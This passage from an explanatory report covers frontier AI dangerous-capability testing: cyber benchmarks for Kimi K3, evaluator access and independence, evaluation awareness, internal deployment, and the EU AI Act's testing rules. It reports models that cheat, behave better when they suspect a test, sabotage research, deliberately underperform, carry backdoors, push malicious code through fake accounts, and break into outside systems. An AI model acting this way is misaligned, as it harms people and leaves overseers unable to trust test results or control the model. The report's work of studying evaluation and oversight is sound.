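| Success rate per attempt | 20% | 30% |
| **Score** | **20%** | **66%** |

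With three attempts but Laboratory A's tools and computation, the score would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, just short of the threshold. With Laboratory B's tools and computation but only one attempt, it would be 30%, so both changes are needed to reach the threshold.

The success rate per attempt lets a reader separate the effect of extra attempts from everything else. If Laboratory B also kept full logs, as the network recommends, it could check roughly how many successes came within the first 10 million tokens. To measure the effect of the tools, someone would have to run the tests again.

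Laboratory B's score is probably the better guide here, since someone attacking a network can often try more than once. But the developer should have specified the number of attempts when it wrote the threshold, so that it couldn't choose the number after seeing the results.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The same difficulty arose in a real test in July 2026, when UK AISI and CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. NIST also lists an earlier joint exercise by the two bodies, on a model before its release. The two bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Kimi K3's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing its weights.

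One of the two tests they ran was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which was then the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, which is running its own code on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

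The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the strongest American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models had succeeded in six and seven out of ten. Whether Kimi K3 crosses a threshold therefore depends on whether the threshold requires a single success or reliable success. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from less than 1% to about 45%.

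UK AISI and CAISI did not test all the models under the same conditions. They turned off system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full capabilities, while Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, so its overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores covered more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The institutes disclosed these differences and gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error.

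The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models, but could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack. The simulated network used in the test had no active defenders and a deliberate route in, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

The institutes published a single set of results, so the exercise also could not show whether two laboratories would independently reach the same answer. To find out how well common methods work, the institutes would need to test the same model separately and compare their scores before discussing them.

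### Should everyone run the same tests?

If every developer ran the same tests, regulators and customers could compare models directly, and a company couldn't pick an easy test that made its model look harmless. Kimi K3's ExploitBench score is informative largely because other models attempted the same 41 tasks.

However, fixed tests tend to lose their value. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then have memorised the answers. A developer that removes the original questions can still use them to generate similar training material. Tests also become saturated, meaning the best models all score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. A fixed test also covers only the dangers its designers thought of, so Vanschoren wants human red-teamers to look for others.

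Leaked test questions affect dangerous-capability tests differently from most benchmarks. A model that has memorised answers about viruses will look more dangerous than it is, and its developer may add unnecessary safeguards. The more serious problem is that a developer that wants a low score could train the model to fail or refuse the known questions while the underlying ability remained. Vanschoren therefore wants standards to guard against deliberate underperformance.

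Keeping some test questions secret makes both problems less likely. ISED recommends holding back a large proportion of each test and comparing a model's results on the public and secret parts. A much higher score on the public questions would suggest that the model had been trained on them. NIST already runs a voluntary programme in which developers submit models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment, though its first tasks involve image analysis, not dangerous capabilities.

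Outside scientists can't easily check whether secret test questions are accurate or relevant, although evaluators can describe how they wrote the questions and publish a few harmless examples. If an evaluator tests a model on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to see the questions. The evaluator would then need either its own copy of the model or a promise that the developer won't keep the questions.

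Another answer is to replace tests regularly. Vanschoren suggests reviewing safety benchmarks every six months, as experts have proposed for tests of general ability. New tests make it harder to compare new models with old ones, but statistical methods can help. UK AISI and CAISI use an approach inspired by item response theory, a method for comparing people who have taken different exams. Their approach estimates task difficulty and model ability together, so evaluators can put models on one scale even if the models did not all attempt the same tasks, provided enough of the tasks overlap.

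On the institutes' scale, a model that scores 400 points more than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model has a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, the stronger model has odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91%. A single scale can still hide important differences, as GLM-5.2's uneven results show.

Standards can also regulate the testing process without specifying the test questions. The NIST and network documents mostly do this, and the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, goes further towards regulating process. It specifies how an organisation should manage its AI work and can apply to makers of general-purpose models, but it contains no tests for dangerous capabilities. Process standards last longer than specific test questions and leave room for better methods. ISED warns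 that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming or hold back innovation.

Both laboratories in the example above could follow a process standard and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. For the most serious risks, a standard probably also needs to specify minimum tools, attempts and computation, and to include a small set of secret tasks that an independent body gives to every frontier model and regularly renews. ISED thinks government institutes are well suited to keeping such tests. To use them before release, the institutes would need early access to every frontier model, which in the United States still depends on voluntary agreements.

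## What can make a test result unreliable

Two laboratories can follow the same standard, get the same result, and both be wrong about a model. The developer may have let them examine too little of it, or controlled what they could publish. The model may behave differently when it detects a test. The developer may have used it internally for weeks before the test, or may give it new tools afterwards. Most of these problems make a model look safer than it is, but some make it look more dangerous.

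### How much an evaluator can see

External evaluators can only examine what a developer lets them examine. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. A developer can give plenty of one and little of another, so readers learn little from hearing that an evaluator "had access".

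With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model requests before release and read its answers, but can't see how it produces them. The best black-box access includes a helpful-only version, the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and the option of switching off the classifiers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further on new data). White-box access lets the evaluator see and change all the model's internal activity, and fine-tune the model towards any goal.

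An evaluator without early access has to wait for the public product, when people are already exposed to any danger the evaluator finds. The product's safeguards hide what the model could do without them, and usage limits may keep the sample too small to support a conclusion.

Black-box access before release avoids these problems, but an evaluator can still try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests. If a model picks a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 1% of the time, an evaluator would have to ask about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An evaluator who could see the token probabilities could find the 1% from a single request. This is harder with longer answers, because a model can word the same dangerous advice in many ways. Charnock and colleagues still think that probabilities can partly make up for a short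 test, because they give a more precise estimate from fewer samples.

Some flaws are very hard to find from the outside. A model may have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance. Having the full training data would not solve this. Fine-tuning and white-box methods can also reveal abilities that prompting did not, but the evidence for this comes from open-weight models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so it is unclear how much those methods would add for the most capable models.

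Evaluators need to know about the training data, the planned deployment, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. If a model doesn't answer a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge, or it may be following the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. An evaluator who hasn't seen the system prompt may mistake one for the other. Evaluators can also learn from full internal reports whether a developer ran its tests only with the safeguards on. Developers often share much less. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was more useful than no information, but METR had to trust that the statement was accurate.

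Time has often been the scarcest of the three. Under the EU's code of practice, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. SecureBio came closer to the code's figure when it got an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra 16 working days before the model's release in November 2026, but it had only about seven working days with the corrected version.

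Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with a helpful-only version and chain of thought | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and classifier responses | Adds a full view of the model's internals and its classifiers |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards | Adds detailed test methods and deployment settings | Adds full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data |
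| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Models whose release depends on the results |

Stronger access also creates risks. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked list of weaknesses in the safeguards would help anyone else plan one. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and white-box access might let someone reconstruct some of its weights. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another. Close supervision also takes time from staff who may be busy preparing the release.

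Most of the paper's remedies come from other industries. Evaluators can work through an API or on the developer's premises, so the weights never leave the developer's servers. Their accounts can expire automatically and show them only what they need, while logs record what they do. Non-disclosure agreements add a legal penalty for leaks, and a dedicated contact person saves everyone time. Charnock and colleagues think these precautions make Level 2 clearly feasible for developers.

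This seems right on security, but some of the remedies could make evaluators less independent. A non-disclosure agreement that protects trade secrets may also stop an evaluator from publishing unfavorable results, and logs can expose an evaluator's secret test questions. The EU's code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so it doesn't settle the matter. However, the European Commission has its own powers to demand access.

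### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

Evaluators who depend on a developer have a reason to be lenient, even if they are honest. A commercial tester may depend on fees from the companies it assesses, although governments pay for their own testing institutes and METR takes donations. Evaluators who take no money from developers still need to be invited to test the next model. Since much outside testing is voluntary, the developer usually decides who sees a model before release and on what terms. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes how even the US government's testing depends on separate agreements with each company.

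METR worked under such terms when it wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) for Anthropic. The company could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but kept all its conclusions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check its reasoning but not the facts behind it. They expect better terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

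A developer's veto over reviews matters even if it is never used, because readers see only the reviews the developer allowed and can't tell how many it blocked. A better contract would let the developer remove only trade secrets and hazardous details, and would have the evaluator state how much the developer removed. METR already publishes a statement of this kind. A law that requires audits could also prevent developers from choosing their own auditors.

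Evaluators also rely on a developer's staff to explain what they are looking at, which is why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 attracted attention. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR published its findings in late August. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust".

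OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and wrote that he had received no fuller explanation. Balesni, who was working with other companies to keep AI models possible to monitor, believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their joint letter, they say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

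The two accounts are partly compatible, since OpenAI may regard as a breach of confidentiality what Korbak regards as a normal part of helping an evaluator. Nobody can judge who is right without knowing what he told METR, and his account of METR's role covers only his own case. Whoever is right, the dismissals may affect future tests. The researchers fear that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement inside OpenAI, and staff elsewhere in the industry may also become more guarded with outsiders. Written rules about what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both the company's secrets and the people who answer questions.

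Government institutes avoid most of these commercial pressures but face political ones. On September 24, 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

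The American official told Politico that the aim of the request was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a serious reason when a model can find flaws in widely used software, and it concerns the order of testing more than whether Britain should test at all. But because of the request, Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, so one experienced evaluator missed a major release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on October 12 that the administration had dropped the request. UK AISI then tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

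A second institute is especially valuable when the first is under pressure from its own government. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. There is no evidence that this has changed a test result, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had. If two governments test the same model and publish their findings separately, it is harder for either to hide an inconvenient result.

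### When a model recognises the test

Evaluators test how models behave as well as what they can do. For example, they may give an agent a task with a tempting shortcut or a restriction in its way and see how it responds. These tests rely on the assumption that the model would respond in roughly the same way in real use. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

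Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise evaluations, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

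A model that considers whether it is being tested does not always act differently as a result. Anthropic tried to measure the cases in which it does, using tools that examine a model's internal activity. An AI judge then scored each transcript of a behavioural test from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of the test had shaped a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company did not estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

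Suspicion seems to be much rarer in normal use than in the safety tests meant to predict behavior there. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a newsletter article, reports that an older model, Opus 4.6, showed unspoken signs of suspecting a test in 16% of safety tests but less than 1% of normal use.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which suspicion affects the model, *s* its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and *u* its rate in the others. The test measures

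*r* = *a·s* + (1 − *a*)*·u*,

but *u* is the better guide to real use. In the worst case, a suspicious model never misbehaves, so *s* = 0 and *u* = *r*/(1 − *a*).

Suppose a model gets through 1,000 test runs without misbehaving. If every run counts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour is about 0.3%. If the model's suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour in 43% of the runs, only 570 are informative and the bound rises only slightly, to about 0.5%. If suspicion affected 96% of the runs, only 40 are informative and the bound is about 7%. The 7% figure is almost certainly too pessimistic for Mythos 5.2, since a model can wonder whether it is being tested and still behave normally. But the gap between the 0.5% and 7% bounds shows why it is important to measure how awareness affects behaviour as well as how often it occurs.

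The blogger peralice (2026) tested this effect directly in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task and one wording, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

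Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was widest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. In a further experiment, telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

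These results may not contradict each other. The line in peralice's experiment told the model roughly what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked by revealing the test's purpose. The experiments also used different models. If Hsu and Arnesen are right that a model's beliefs about the test's purpose matter most, evaluators can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed margin to every score, because the error may be in either direction.

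It also becomes harder to tell whether a new model is really safer. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real software developer. Anthropic and UK AISI later found it the most aggressive of the models they compared. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Either explanation would produce the same good score, so more tests of the same kind won't settle the question.

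Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They recreated the July test to examine the defence, which a developer might raise, that a model attacked someone only because it believed the target was simulated. Mythos 5 frequently concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A model's belief that it is in a simulation can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation got into real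 companies' systems.

The most obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates the settings in which people use models. Hsu and Arnesen's approach of comparing test results with real use is probably more reliable because it measures the error directly, but it only works for models already in use. Evaluators can also look for signs of awareness inside the model, as Anthropic did, though most outside evaluators lack the access to do so. The problem may get worse before these methods mature. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

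### What happens before and after the test

A test before public release can come too late to protect people and systems inside the company. Anthropic seems to have recognised this with Claude Mythos Preview, when it introduced a 24-hour review before letting the model work more widely as an agent internally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, while Anthropic was monitoring internal use. The company had been concerned about long tasks on networked computers, which are hard to examine in a day.

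The strongest models may never undergo a release test. Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to the report, these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believe that the strongest can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others think training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

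Axios's report relies on employees' accounts, and neither company has published test results that outsiders could use to check them. But if the report is broadly accurate, a rule that requires testing only before release has a serious gap, because a company could use a model internally for months to write code and do research without the rule ever applying. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

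Testing a model before internal use, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, would close part of this gap. UK AISI has developed tests that simulate a model doing safety research inside an AI company, to find out whether it would sabotage the work. It ran them with Anthropic on pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. However, a simulation can't replace watching a model during its weeks of real work, which is when Mythos Preview's worst behaviour appeared.

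A model can become more dangerous after release even if nobody changes its weights. Charnock and colleagues note that scaffolding, the software that gives an agent its tools and manages its work, can greatly affect performance. In the earlier example of two laboratories, better tools and more attempts raised the same model's score from 20% to 66%. A customer could add those tools a month after the developer relied on the lower score.

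More computation has a similar effect. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 0.1% of attempts. An evaluator who makes 100 independent attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success at all. If the cost of computation later falls by a factor of ten, an attacker could make 1,000 attempts for the same money. The chance of at least one success would then be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The evaluator's result would have been accurate, but it would no longer describe what an attacker could afford.

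Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards or improve its performance at a particular task, so Charnock and colleagues think it especially important to let evaluators fine-tune the model if customers will be able to. The developer's own changes before release can also make a result out of date. A test that takes 20 working days may begin on a different version from the one released, while a shorter test on the final version may be less thorough. The best compromise is probably to run the long tests early, repeat the most important ones on the final version, and test again whenever the developer adds a major tool or allows a new kind of fine-tuning. None of this works for an open-weight model, because the developer doesn't know what other people have added to it.

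### What a clean result supports

A clean result is evidence about one version of a model, tested with particular tools, effort and access. It can be quite strong evidence on a narrow question. If independent evaluators fine-tuned a model, gave it good tools, made hundreds of attempts and were free to publish, but still couldn't get it to complete a dangerous task, there is good reason to think that most attackers would fail too, at least for now. A clean result on behaviour deserves less confidence. If the model suspected it was being tested in nearly every run, its good conduct may show little more than how it acts under that suspicion.

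People who still find testing worthwhile mostly accept these limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring of training and internal use, and with audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. It explains what each method can reveal and where it falls short. Combining methods is meant to catch problems that a single method would miss. This is more likely to work if the methods fail for different reasons, as fixed tests and monitoring of real work probably do.

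The case for testing is strongest when a test finds a problem. SecureBio's warning about DNA screening led OpenAI to correct GPT-6.2 Astra before release, even though SecureBio had only a few weeks to test and OpenAI had supplied the model. Testing can therefore be worthwhile even if it misses many problems.

A developer still needs to be careful after a clean test result. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that evaluation before deployment remains necessary, but that control should rest mainly on releasing a model in stages, monitoring it in use, handling incidents, and requiring periodic reauthorisation. On this view, a good test result would justify moving to the next stage, where the developer could still limit or withdraw the model if it behaved differently in real use.

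## What the law requires in the European Union, with three comparisons

In the European Union, developers that sell the most capable models must by law test them for severe risks. The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The testing duties took effect in August 2025, but developers got two more years to comply for models already on the market. Other parts of the Act deal with high-risk uses such as hiring. The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, and has had the power to do so only since August 2, 2026.

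### From training to release

The strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk because they match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. Regulators can't easily measure ability while a model is still in training, so Article 51 uses computation as a substitute. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common approximation for the number of operations is

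*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters it would be just over. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that is equally capable, and Article 52 lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold is an exception.

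Articles 53 and 54 require providers of general-purpose models to document their models, summarise the training data and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

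Article 55 gives little detail on how to do any of this. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, and in particular in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Suppose a provider that follows the code learns on March 1 that a model in training will pass the threshold, and wants to release it on May 3. Its main deadlines would be:

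| Step | Rule | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold | March 15 |
| Approve a safety framework | Within four weeks of notification, and at least two weeks before release | April 12 |
| Send the framework to the AI Office | Within five business days of approval | April 19 |
| Finish the full risk assessment | Before release | May 2 |
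| Send the AI Office a report on the model | By release | May 3 |

External testing tightens the schedule. The code suggests a public call of 20 business days to find an evaluator and at least 20 more business days for most evaluations. A provider that spent 20 business days on each would have to start by about March 8, a week after learning that the model would pass the threshold.

The full risk assessment has four steps. The provider identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The provider itself then decides whether to release the model. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the provider's report and might not receive it until the day of release. The Office can allow a provider acting in good faith to send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as an interim report explains why the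 provider went ahead. By contrast, a company needs a regulator's permission before it can sell a new medicine.

### How the code regulates testing

During development, a provider runs quick, often automated tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework. A trigger might be a certain amount of training computation, a date, or the moment staff first get access. These tests don't have to meet the code's standards of rigour, but a worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

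Trigger points partly address the problem of internal use. Signatories also promise to stop developing or using a model if its risks are unacceptable. But the code guarantees a full assessment only before release and when something seriously undermines an earlier report, so a model used only inside the company could go without one.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a provider divides each of the code's four specified risks into tiers. It must define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The framework must also outline the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the provider expects to reach the next one. The provider then allows a safety margin for weak elicitation, safeguards that fail, and later improvements in the model. For example, if a tier begins when a model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and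 better elicitation might add 15 points, a cautious provider would act when the model solves 35%.

The requirement for measurable tiers seems to address Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic never said what result would count as crossing its CB-2 threshold. It may not go far enough, because the code doesn't require the measure to be a number, and each provider still decides where its tiers begin.

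Appendix 3.2 sets a stricter elicitation standard than the international guidance, which requires no minimum effort. Evaluators must use state-of-the-art techniques that reduce the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the provider's risk scenario and the tools the model is likely to have in normal use.

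Laboratory A's test in the earlier example allowed one attempt and only a command line. It would probably fall short of the standard if the scenario involved a criminal group that could buy code-analysis software and try three times. But the provider writes the scenario and could justify weaker tests by assuming a weaker attacker, so the AI Office will need to check the scenarios as carefully as the test scores.

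Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, with two exemptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on light tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk, and the provider must know of no other reason to think it more dangerous. The reference model must itself have been through the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the chapter appeared. This requirement should help stop small increases in ability from accumulating unnoticed.

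The other exemption is for a provider that searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. That provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why it had no evaluator. This is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce. But a provider could make its search more likely to fail by offering poor terms, and the code doesn't define what counts as a fair offer.

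The provider's report to the AI Office must include enough detail for someone to check its reasoning, including the case for regarding the risks as acceptable, the conditions under which that case would fail, all the relevant test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office gets the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The provider must update the report if new tools, further training or more computation materially change what the model can do. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must repeat the assessment before customers get the new version. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

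### Signing the code, or not

A provider that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with Article 55 until the EU has formal technical standards. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories keep to the code. The Commission also has to take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. But signing doesn't protect a provider from investigation, and only following a formal standard would create a legal presumption of compliance.

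A provider that doesn't sign the code has the same duties under the Act, but has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the provider compare those methods with the code and explain the gaps, and warns that it may receive more requests for information and access. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

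### What the Commission can do

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether a provider complies, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

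Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model, or ignores a measure under Article 93. The fine doesn't compensate victims, though a breach may also matter in a claim for damages.

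*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, explains how evaluations and fines work in practice. It allows access at least as deep as the highest level Charnock and colleagues proposed. The European Commission can ask for the model's weights, source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. It can ask for everything the provider's own employees have. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a routine check of documents shouldn't lead to a demand for weights.

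The Commission may also require the provider to turn off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. This helps keep the test questions secret from the developer. But without the logs, it would be harder to trace a leak if someone stole the weights during an evaluation.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with a provider, their earlier appointments by the Commission, and their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. That flexibility is probably necessary, because the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models often gained it by working with the developers. A provider can object to an expert, but only the Commission can end the appointment.

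The Commission's strongest new power is to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. It can do so only if there is both an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the law. If a provider had followed every rule and its model still turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93.

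Providers also have procedural rights. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow it at least 21 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the file. In general, the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years in total.

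### How it has used these powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It didn't write to some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

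The Commission took a firmer tone after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. On September 11 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission asked both companies about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

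*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of December 4 that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies, so it has not yet used its stronger powers against either company.

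Any case may depend on whether the Act covers the incidents. Lawyers disagree about this, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

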